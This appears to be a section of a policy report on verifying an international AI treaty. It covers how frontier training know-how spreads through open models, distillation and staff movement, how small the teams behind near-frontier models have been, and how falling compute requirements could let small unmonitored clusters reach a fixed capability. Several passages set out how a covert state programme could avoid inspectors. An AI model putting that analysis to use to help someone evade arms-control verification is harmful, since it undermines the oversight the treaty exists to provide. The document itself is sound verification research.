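| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 13 points more than DeepSeek-V3 with only about a quarter more compute. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods, data and post-training, including the move to reasoning. DeepSeek described many of its methods but kept its data private, much as the US government's Smyth Report of 1945 outlined the atomic bomb project but left out the engineering.

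### Repeating R1's reinforcement learning

R1 was the first open-weight model to come close to OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this kind of long reasoning a few months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its reinforcement learning, but not its training data. Outsiders could then train another model on R1's outputs or try to repeat the reinforcement learning themselves.

Training a model on R1's outputs is easy. DeepSeek did it first, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens were enough, less than a thousandth of the text used to pre-train Olmo 3. The smaller the copy, the worse it performed. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, its 32-billion-parameter copy 72.6 and the smallest copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, 28.9.

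Repeating the reinforcement learning gives better evidence of know-how, but the results are easy to misread. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open work of this kind started from open-weight models whose pre-training data is unknown. If that data included a benchmark's questions, the training may only be helping the model recall them. They cite experiments in which meaningless rewards raised scores as much as correct ones, which would be strange if the model were learning to reason, and cases where fixing the prompt's format helped more than the reinforcement learning did.

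Their own experiments avoid much of this problem. They trained a set of models called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to their 7-billion-parameter base model in mathematics, programming, following precise instructions and a mixture of these. They first removed problems that also appeared in the pre-training data, and they published the training problems and the code. However, the base model had already seen worked reasoning, which the team included in a late stage of its pre-training.

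The team trained the larger Olmo 3 Think model on long worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, and saw gains at every stage. The first reinforcement-learning run took about five days, including at least one lost to unstable equipment. They later continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. At $2 per chip-hour, the extension would cost about $226,000, so cost alone would not stop many outsiders from attempting it.

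An outside team has shown that the general method works on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and anyone can inspect its data and code. The team has not reproduced R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token but selects them from a much larger total. DeepSeek also trained R1 from a different base model, using its own training problems. Olmo 3 relied on synthetic reasoning examples, and Epoch AI classes its pipeline as one that included distillation, or training on another model's outputs. Many researchers outside the top companies could therefore learn to run reasoning training at moderate scale, but there is little evidence that they could do it at R1's scale without help from an existing model.

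### What outsiders still have to work out

Data mixtures may be the most valuable thing that the leading developers keep private. A company can copy an architecture from one paragraph of a rival's report, but to find a good mixture it has to train many small models on different mixtures, and the best one may not be the best at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues designed a set of tests for this, because small models often do no better than chance on mathematics and programming. Anyone can now use their mixture, but it suits a model of 32 billion parameters, and nobody knows how well it would work for a model trained with sixty times the compute.

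Public reinforcement-learning environments are also scarce. An environment consists of tasks, any software the model needs to attempt them, and a program that scores the result. Epoch AI argues that companies trying to catch up will probably have to build their own, because training only on another model's answers does not teach reasoning skills that work in many contexts. Ettinger and colleagues released their environments for mathematics, programming and some other areas, but say that the theory of this kind of training is poorly developed. They had to run each post-training stage several times to find settings that suited their model, and a team with a different base model would have to do the same.

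Recovery from hardware failure gets harder as clusters grow. Suppose each chip, with its cables and power supply, fails on average once every 50,000 hours, and any failure stops the run. A cluster of 1,024 chips would then stop about once every two days, and a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour. If each restart took 20 minutes, the larger cluster would spend most of its time recovering. Its engineers need software that works around a failed chip without stopping, and a quick way to tell a broken cable from a mistake in the training method. A newcomer can learn from Olmo 3's logs how a team handled failures on 1,024 chips, but not how to keep a much larger cluster running.

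Developers also learn from failed experiments, which they rarely publish. In 2025 the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI both used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they could read everything their competitors had published. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. An experienced researcher can save a covert programme months by telling it which ideas not to try. Knowing what fails is a large part of tacit knowledge in AI, so a project with every public paper and codebase would still want to recruit at least a few people from a leading laboratory.

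### The four-month lag

The leading companies' secrecy has evidently not stopped open-weight models from staying close behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap has grown slightly.

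The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It counted an open-weight model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, which is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

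Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. These scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, makes a similar criticism of another composite index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results with longer lags, about seven months on a furniture-assembly test in September 2026 and six to seven months on cyber tasks in October.

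Even a precise estimate of the lag would measure the capability of released models, which is a poor guide to how many people can make them. Anyone could download Kimi K2.6 on the day of its release, but the people who knew how to train it were still Moonshot's staff. A covert programme that downloads it gets a strong model to use and adapt, but not a team that can train the next one. The gap between fully open models and the frontier is a better guide to how many people can train such models, and that gap is wider.

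The lag can also make the followers look less skilled than they are. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and a company with less compute will train weaker models even if its researchers know just as much. Training also takes time, and Epoch AI supposes that a company might need three months for a new run even if it learned a new method on the day of a rival's release. A four-month lag would then leave about a month for working out what the rival did. It is more likely that the followers were already working on similar ideas or found a faster way to catch up.

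### Distillation

Distillation is one faster way to learn from another company's model. Strictly, it means training a model to match another model's internal probabilities, but companies now use the word for training on another model's written answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Google has made similar complaints. According to Fast Company Middle East, one party allegedly sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to work out how it reasons. The accusations come from competitors with a commercial interest in restricting access, but the copies of R1 show that the method works.

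Distillation makes the lag a less reliable measure of know-how because a distilled model inherits abilities that its developer did not have to discover. Epoch AI tentatively thinks distillation could reduce the compute a company needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold. A developer that used it heavily could score well on the index while knowing little about how to create good reasoning data from scratch. The four-month figure therefore probably exaggerates how far frontier know-how has spread, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much, because they don't know how much of the recent catching up came from distillation.

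Distillation could reduce the number of experts that a covert programme starting well behind the permitted frontier would need to catch up. Once it caught up, it would have no stronger model to copy and would have to do its own research to go further. Companies could also limit who may use their best models. Large-scale copying leaves records of millions of queries, which inspectors would find in the companies' systems rather than by interviewing researchers.

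### How unpublished knowledge travels

Some of what closed companies withhold gets out through people. Wang told Schneider and Hauser that ideas spread through staff who leave and at San Francisco parties, where former classmates and colleagues talk. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Two founders of the French company Mistral had worked on Llama at Meta, and Fanelli thought Mistral's model was better than Llama for its size.

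Wang also said in that interview that no open model came near the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. DeepSeek-V3 passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index at the end of the same year. DeepSeek had published its own innovations, so its researchers could do original work, and much of their progress need not have depended on anyone who had left an American company.

Outsiders can also reconstruct a method once they know it works. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. SemiAnalysis, an industry research newsletter, describes a repeating cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then loses its lead as others work out what it did and copy it.

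Tracking experts would catch only some of the spread of know-how. Records of job moves would show which countries were hiring experienced people, and the arrival of a few former OpenAI or DeepSeek researchers at an obscure institute would be a useful warning. But a team that learned from Olmo 3's code, DeepSeek's papers and its own experiments might never hire anyone inspectors were following. It would probably progress more slowly and waste more compute than a team with experienced leaders, but a government willing to accept the delay could use such a team to avoid this kind of tracking.

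## What do small teams that came close to the frontier show?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and claimed it was as good as leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It credited 150 researchers and engineers with the work. Seven months later Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, came close to the frontier with a team of similar size. These companies are the best public evidence of how many people a covert programme would need. They also suggest that the pool of people who can direct a frontier run may be larger than David Luan's estimate of 150, because several companies that few people had heard of in 2022 have now directed one.

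### Five models and the people behind them

The table gives the number of people each developer credited, except for xAI, where the figure is the number of people on LinkedIn who named the company as their employer. Epoch AI estimated the compute for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The compute figures for V4-Pro and Trinity Large assume six FLOP per parameter per token. Points are on Epoch AI's index.

| Model (developer) | People | Leaders' earlier experience | Training compute (FLOP) | Time since founding | Gap at release |
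|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek), December 2024 | 150 in research and engineering | Founder ran a hedge fund with its own AI cluster | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About a year and a half | 10 points behind OpenAI's o1 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), July 2025 | 168 in all roles | Founder had done research at Google and Meta | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Just over two years | 6 points behind Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | About 3,000 employees of all kinds | Founders came from OpenAI, Google and other large laboratories | Not published | Just over two years | Among the best available |
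| Trinity Large (Arcee AI), early 2026 | 66 at three companies | Had trained much smaller models | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Two to three years | More than a year behind on science questions |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek), 2026 | 270 in research and engineering | Had trained DeepSeek-V3 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Nearly three years | Three to six months, by its own estimate |

The usual headcount for DeepSeek-V3 is 199, but the list in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes 31 data annotators and 18 people in business and compliance. That leaves at most 150 who could have designed or run the training, and ten of them had already left the company. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, the training cost about $5.5 million and took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. This is equivalent to 2,048 chips running for 57 days. The $5.5 million excludes salaries and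 earlier experiments, so a government starting from nothing could not expect to build a similar model for that price.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that the company's new model trailed the frontier by three to six months, because it did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests. DeepSeek chose and ran these tests itself, although the estimate fits Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that this smaller model matches closed ones on most benchmarks and can complete over 95 per cent of real-world tasks. That percentage depends heavily on which tasks the company means. The gaps it admits are more informative. The model still does worse on scientific work that needs expert knowledge and on tasks involving images.

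Moonshot and xAI are a useful comparison because both started in 2023 and released these models in the same month. xAI had far more staff and one of the world's largest computing clusters, and its model scored 6 points higher. The headcounts are not directly comparable, since xAI's 3,000 include salespeople and people who write or grade training examples. Still, it seems a company can get most of the way to the frontier with at most a few hundred people, and that much of the remaining gap comes from compute.

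Arcee AI, an American start-up, worked with an even smaller group. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 main authors, 16 from Arcee and seven from Prime Intellect, which managed the computing clusters. A third company, DatologyAI, had 30 people on the project and prepared all the pre-training data, which included generating more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code. Thirteen more Arcee employees bring the total to 66. Data therefore took more people than any other part of the work.

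The team trained models of 6 billion and 26 billion parameters before attempting one of 400 billion on 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips. The first attempts at the large model failed. Most of its layers contain 256 sub-networks, and a router picks four of them for each token. The router sent more and more tokens to a few sub-networks until others stopped being useful, and the model stopped improving. Small fixes, such as lowering the learning rate, helped only for a while. Short of time, the team made six changes at once, and the next run worked. Sirovatka and colleagues still don't know which of the changes solved the problem.

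Before post-training, Trinity Large was competitive with GLM 4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. But the team had used most of its cluster time for pre-training and had little left for the later stages. The released version scored 63.3 on graduate-level science questions, about 8 points below DeepSeek's R1 from a year earlier, and 24.4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1. Its developers call it a preliminary release. Trinity Large shows that 66 people can pre-train a large model, but they did not bring it close to the frontier.

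### Do small teams show that expertise has spread?

Small teams that came close to the frontier do not clearly show that expertise is too widespread to verify a treaty through people. In 2022 a handful of companies could train a leading model. By 2025 at least two young Chinese companies, each with fewer than 200 credited people, had come close despite American restrictions on the chips they could buy. If they could learn how in about two years, so could others, and a state could assemble a capable team without hiring anyone that inspectors were watching. But this argument rests on three doubtful assumptions: that the teams learned mostly from public sources, that they didn't depend on unusual resources, and that other teams trying the same thing would usually succeed.

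Many of the small companies started with experienced people. The founders of xAI came from the leading laboratories, two founders of Mistral had worked on Meta's Llama, and the founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI. But experience didn't bring immediate success. In the podcast that Schneider and Hauser published in August 2024, Alessio Fanelli said that Anthropic had matched GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. Anthropic has since become one of the leading companies, so veterans may need several years and a lot of money to catch up with their former employer.

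DeepSeek is the best counterexample, because its founder came from finance and most of its staff came from inside China. But its researchers had gained experience from earlier training runs before V3, and they had already tested two of the main features of V3's design in its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2. A state could build experience the same way, but its first few models would be worse, and each one would give inspectors and intelligence services more time to notice the project.

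Small teams also relied on what others had published. Arcee's engineers adapted DeepSeek's methods for splitting text into tokens and for spreading work evenly across the model's sub-networks. They modified TorchTitan, a public training program, and when one measure of stability kept rising, they copied a mid-run fix from Stanford's Marin project. They also used a stronger model's answers in post-training. The team could be this small partly because hundreds of people elsewhere had done the research and published it. A covert programme could use everything published before a treaty came into force. If the treaty also banned research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, others would stop publishing new methods, and the programme would have to rely on its own people for further advances.

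Compute is the resource that small teams most often lack. Adept, Luan's start-up, had experienced researchers and raised $450 million, but Luan told Heath that he moved to Amazon because Adept could not have paid for the clusters needed for the remaining research. This supports Luan's advice that a frontier laboratory should have "tiny teams with lots of compute", but it also means that team size alone is weak evidence of whether a group can reach the frontier. A government that hid 150 excellent researchers would also have to hide the chips they used.

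Failures are the hardest to account for because companies rarely publish reports on models that disappointed them. According to a Stanford count cited by Schneider and Hauser, organisations released 149 foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2023. Almost two-thirds were open, and in Shawn Wang's view none of those came near GPT-4. Most of the developers were probably not trying to reach the frontier, so the success rate among serious attempts must have been higher than these figures suggest, but nobody has a good count of serious attempts. If, as an illustration, 20 teams of about 150 people tried and two succeeded, a state with a team of that size would have a 10 per cent chance of success at each attempt. It would need about seven independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

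### Large companies that fell behind

Staff and money don't guarantee success either. Meta credited 559 people on Llama 3, nearly four times as many researchers and engineers as DeepSeek credited on V3. By the six-FLOP rule, the largest Llama 3 model also took more than ten times as much compute as V3. Yet V3 came out five months later and beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in 2025, and Meta hired the head of Scale AI to lead a reorganised effort.

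Amazon had money, chips and experienced people, including Luan and most of Adept's technical staff. Yet Heath told him in an August 2025 interview that Amazon's Nova models did not rank with Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini. Luan didn't dispute this. He was betting on the next change in training methods, and thought his lab was less than a year from a breakthrough in training agents by trial and error. CRN reports that Amazon reorganised its AI division late that year. When Luan left, six months after the interview, Bonifield wrote that the company was struggling to keep up.

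Outsiders can't tell why either company fell behind. Poor choices of method, internal politics and competing priorities are all plausible causes, and a covert programme could suffer from any of them. Its mistakes would also be harder to correct, because its managers could not openly hire a replacement for someone who had failed or compare notes with rivals at a conference.

### Why extra people add little

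Luan thinks model training has some of the worst diseconomies of scale he has ever seen, apart perhaps from sports teams, where ten of the best players are worth more than 100 middling ones. He argues that anyone's decision might interfere with anyone else's. If so, the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 11,175 among 150. In practice, managers limit the problem by giving a few people control of the main design, which is another reason the leaders matter more than the headcount.

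Arcee's unstable runs are an example of interference. The team suspected the router, the number format, the way documents shared a training sequence, and several other features, any of which might have made the others worse. More engineers could not have found the cause without more chips and time to test the changes separately, so adding people to this part of the work helps only if they also have more compute.

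However, developers have found ways to divide post-training. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. It then combined them by training a single model to generate its own answers and match the probabilities that the specialists assigned to those answers. Teams could therefore work on different specialists without affecting one another's results, at least until the final stage. For V4.1-Flash, the company kept the established training methods and improved the model mainly by expanding the automated production of data, tasks and practice environments. Building many environments is much easier to divide among 50 people than designing one pre-training run.

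The growth of successful teams also counts against a strong version of Luan's claim. DeepSeek credited 80 per cent more researchers and engineers on V4 than on V3, and OpenAI's list grew between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of the extra people probably worked on making the models cheaper to run or on new features, which a covert programme could skip. But companies that compete this hard would be unlikely to keep adding people to their main projects if the extra people did not help. Luan also had a reason to favour small teams, since he was recruiting for a small lab and warned listeners that they would have little chance to try their own ideas at a place with 3,000 people.

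### How quickly a register of experts goes out of date

Tracking experts requires a register of who they are. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had begun only three or four years earlier, so a register of leading researchers that was not updated would miss some of the most important ones after a similar period. He thinks junior people can advance quickly because anyone who asks four or five questions about AI research will reach an unsolved problem, and can then become the world's expert on it. A register of people who can usefully staff a project would go out of date sooner, because a talented recruit can start contributing within a year.

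DeepSeek's lists of researchers and engineers provide a rough test of whether a register of experts would stay current. A register made from the V3 report in December 2024 would have included fewer than half of the 270 names on the V4 list in 2026, because about 140 were new. But of the 140 people who were still at the company when it published the V3 report, 121 to 125 appear on the V4 list without a mark showing that they have left. The exact number is uncertain because the company gives some people's initials in one report and may give their full names in the other.

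Departures are therefore a smaller problem than arrivals, at least at a growing company. Some newcomers may have worked at other AI companies, so a worldwide register would already include them. Others probably came straight from universities, and inspectors could find them only by watching doctoral students, interns and recruits from fields such as physics before they joined. Updating the register every year would help but would still depend on companies naming their staff. DeepSeek does this voluntarily, and a state preparing to cheat could tell its companies to stop long before the covert programme began.

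### How few people would be enough

These cases suggest that the minimum team for training a model near the frontier is roughly 70 to 170 technical staff. DeepSeek and Moonshot show that 150 to 170 can be enough, given good leaders, several thousand chips and a few years of practice. The lower end is a guess based on Arcee, whose 66 people trained a sound base model but ran out of time for post-training. They might have come much closer to the frontier with a longer booking on the cluster, but there is no public example of a team that small doing so. These numbers exclude the people who build data centres, supply chips or guard the site.

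Advancing the frontier probably takes more people, and 100 to 500 is a reasonable range. The upper end comes from OpenAI's list for GPT-5, and the lower end from its core team of 85 for GPT-4, the leading model in 2023. Those numbers were enough for a company in a hurry. A slower project could perhaps manage with not many more than 85, although the GPT-4 core team could rely on about 200 other people. Luan describes a frontier laboratory's job as building a factory that repeatedly produces better models, rather than training any one model. Such a factory needs people to prepare the next model's data, test new methods and repair the software while others finish the current model.

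The larger range would soon apply to a covert programme, because a treaty that stopped the leading companies would leave the programme with nobody to follow.

Even a team of 500 would be small compared with most secret state projects. If each member had an illustrative one-in-1,000 chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be about 7 per cent for a team of 70, 16 per cent for 170 and 39 per cent for 500. Tracking would be a more serious threat to the larger teams. If 500 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies normally left each year, and a state recruited another 170, departures would rise by about a third. A state could avoid that rise by recruiting graduates and training them itself, but the training would take years.

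## Do falling compute requirements let more people cross a fixed capability threshold?

A treaty is likely to focus on a fixed level of capability, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, while the frontier keeps moving. When a developer first reaches that level, only the few people who can train a frontier model know how to do it. Better methods and cheaper chips then let smaller organisations do the same, so the number of people who can reach that level grows even if the number who can train a frontier model does not.

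### Who gets there first and who follows

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to chips that deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer operations. It models performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money spent on compute, *f*ₕ turns money into operations and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. Both functions improve with time.

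Falling compute requirements have two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had earlier described for training data. Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of compute yields better performance, so the developer with the most compute reaches a level nobody has reached before. Suppose a capability requires 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP can reach it in a year, and one limited to 10²³ FLOP in about three. By then, a developer that still uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP gets performance that would have required 27 times as much compute at the start.

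Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to encounter dangerous capabilities first. They see the time before others catch up as a chance to prepare, for instance by using a stronger model to find and fix software flaws that weaker models could exploit. This time helps less where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology. In practice, the leaders also keep some of their methods secret and raise their budgets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

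A treaty that capped training but not research would shrink this interval. If every declared developer had to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a group with a tenth of that compute would be about two years behind them. The leaders could no longer extend their lead by using more compute.

### How fast the requirement falls

The usual estimate, that compute requirements fall threefold each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper starts from a scaling law, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ, which predicts a model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training text *D*. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The paper then replaces *N* and *D* with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year, so that a newer model performs like an older one with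 more parameters and more training text. The best fit to past models implied that the compute needed for a given error halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. The data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training.

Other estimates made about the same time are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a threefold estimate based on the prices of open models.

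*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster rate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, and a fast rate strengthens MIRI's case for acting soon. The paper measures catch-up, which is how quickly others reach an existing capability with less compute. For each score level on a composite of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The data covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The compute needed fell 16-fold per year at the median level and almost 60-fold per year in a weighted average. Followers can move this fast because they know the goal is attainable and can train on a stronger model's answers.

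Estimates of the yearly fall in compute for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is fragile. One critic, commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Without them the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, so the critic withdrew that objection but still thought the spread too wide to trust. Yet the critic forecast a roughly 13-fold fall in the year to September 2026, from 3.8 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP for one benchmark level. The post's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

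Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, ran into the same difficulty when they estimated progress directly from pairs of similar models. Their highest estimate of yearly capability improvement at a fixed training budget was 16 times their lowest. They also warn that careless use of the method could turn a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart into a figure of 5¹² (about 240 million) a year, by compounding it over twelve months.

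Epoch AI's later essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds that published estimates of the yearly fall in pre-training compute requirements range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) gives the range as 3 to 60.

### From 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to sixteen chips

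The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval above 10²², and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at half their theoretical speed, which is optimistic, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 7.3 days to reach 10²². Suppose training a model with some capability takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 used. The same 16 chips could do it in about a week once the requirement has fallen 300-fold, which takes ln 300 ÷ ln *r* years if it falls by a factor of *r* each year.

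| Annual fall | Source of the rate | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough | Earliest finish on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 5.2 | 2.6 years |
| 6-fold | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.2 | 1.9 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.5 | 1.6 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.1 | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.4 | 1.0 years |

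The last column accounts for the fact that a group with 16 chips need not wait until the run takes only a week. Today the run would take six years. If the group waits *t* years before starting, it finishes after *t* + 6/*r*ᵗ years. At a threefold annual fall (*r* = 3), it finishes soonest by waiting 1.7 years and then training for 11 months. A small unmonitored cluster therefore becomes a problem about twice as soon as the one-week figure suggests.

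Better hardware doesn't change these times, because the draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, but it does make the permitted cluster cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.3-fold annual gain in computing power per dollar. At that rate, the $500,000 set of chips would cost about $230,000 after three years.

The draft's numbers, which date from November 2025, are also becoming outdated. If compute requirements fall threefold each year, a capability that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP then will need about 10²⁴ by November 2026, which is the draft's proposed ceiling.

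### Why the extrapolation may fail

Much of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency may be a by-product of bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total efficiency gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to Transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against the amount of training text. Both changes help more as runs get larger, and the compute budgets of notable models were growing about fourfold a year at the time.

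If this explanation is right, the efficiency gains from giant runs would not carry down to a run of 10²² FLOP, and a treaty that capped the size of runs would also slow progress. Epoch AI calculates that the result implies a 2.2-fold gain a year, which would put the one-week run about seven years away. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which bigger runs can't explain.

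Better data is the other likely cause of falling compute requirements. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Cleaner text, synthetic examples and distillation probably account for a large part of the difference. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the original training compute. A covert group could still get the savings from distillation under a treaty, for any capability that an open-weight model already has, by keeping that model and training on its answers.

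Benchmarks are also a poor stand-in for a dangerous capability. In the MIRI analysis, the compute needed to reach one benchmark level fell 210-fold a year, partly because EXAONE 4.0, with 1.2 billion parameters, reached the same band as Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. Few people would accept the small model as a substitute in difficult work. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model of about one billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, and a network that small can hold only so much specialist knowledge. It could make up for some of this by reasoning for longer, which would shift compute from training to use.

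For a demanding capability, the wait for the one-week run is therefore plausibly two and a half to seven years. The 60-fold rate seems more useful as a warning of how fast compute requirements could fall than as a prediction of how fast they will.

### How many developers have passed each level

Model counts measure how quickly the number of models above a fixed FLOP threshold grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) both project this growth. Their counts of existing models are from the first half or middle of 2025.

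| Training compute | Models so far | Projected models |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 | – |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning); about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 (Epoch AI) |
| Within a tenth of the largest run | – | 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025 to 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |

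The threshold in the bottom row moves with the frontier, and that row hardly changes. The other rows use fixed thresholds, and more models cross them each year than the year before. To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, growing about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training released models. They divided that share among large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. The results are sensitive to investment. Epoch AI expects 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 if investment levels off, and 528 if it booms.

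Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers: seven American companies, three Chinese ones, France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. If developers continued to average nearly three models each, the median projection of 165 models by the end of 2028 would mean about 60 developers. If each had the 70 to 170 technical staff that a near-frontier model seems to need, they would employ 4,000 to 10,000 in total, compared with roughly 5,000 at all the top companies in 2025. The 2028 staffing estimate may be too high, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP should be far from the frontier by then.

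The list also misses some of the most relevant teams. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are absent because their near-frontier models used too little compute to qualify, and a covert programme would not announce its models. Coverage is even thinner below the frontier. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP were notable enough to enter the dataset behind the projections. Sixteen H100s could complete a 10²³ FLOP training run in about ten weeks, so a few hundred existing models could each have been trained on an unmonitored cluster.

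### Does a smaller run need fewer experts?

Smaller training runs remove some of the work. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so nobody has to divide a computation among thousands of chips or manage a data centre. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, as the earlier example assumed, a cluster of 16 would break down about once in 130 days, and a one-week run would usually finish uninterrupted. Mistakes also cost less, because at $2 per chip-hour that week costs about $5,400, compared with roughly $5.5 million for DeepSeek-V3's final run. For the price of one senior engineer, newcomers can fail many times and learn through practice some of the tacit knowledge that once required a job at a leading company.

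Training GPT-2 was an achievement for OpenAI in 2019. By 2025, Schons and colleagues were using the ability to train such a model as a screening test for staff at consulting firms. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the start-up Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

But compute requirements fall because researchers find better methods, and a small group has to know those methods to benefit. If a leading company discovers how to reach V3's level with 10²² FLOP and keeps the method private, outsiders can't use it until it leaks or they rediscover it. Rediscovering it takes many experiments, and researchers with only 16 chips can't check which ideas work at larger scale.

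Whether the method has been published therefore matters more than the size of the run. With published code and data, ten competent engineers might be enough. If each had the illustrative one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the project in a year, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 1 per cent. A group without a published method would need experienced researchers and much more compute, and would look much like the small companies that have come close to the frontier.

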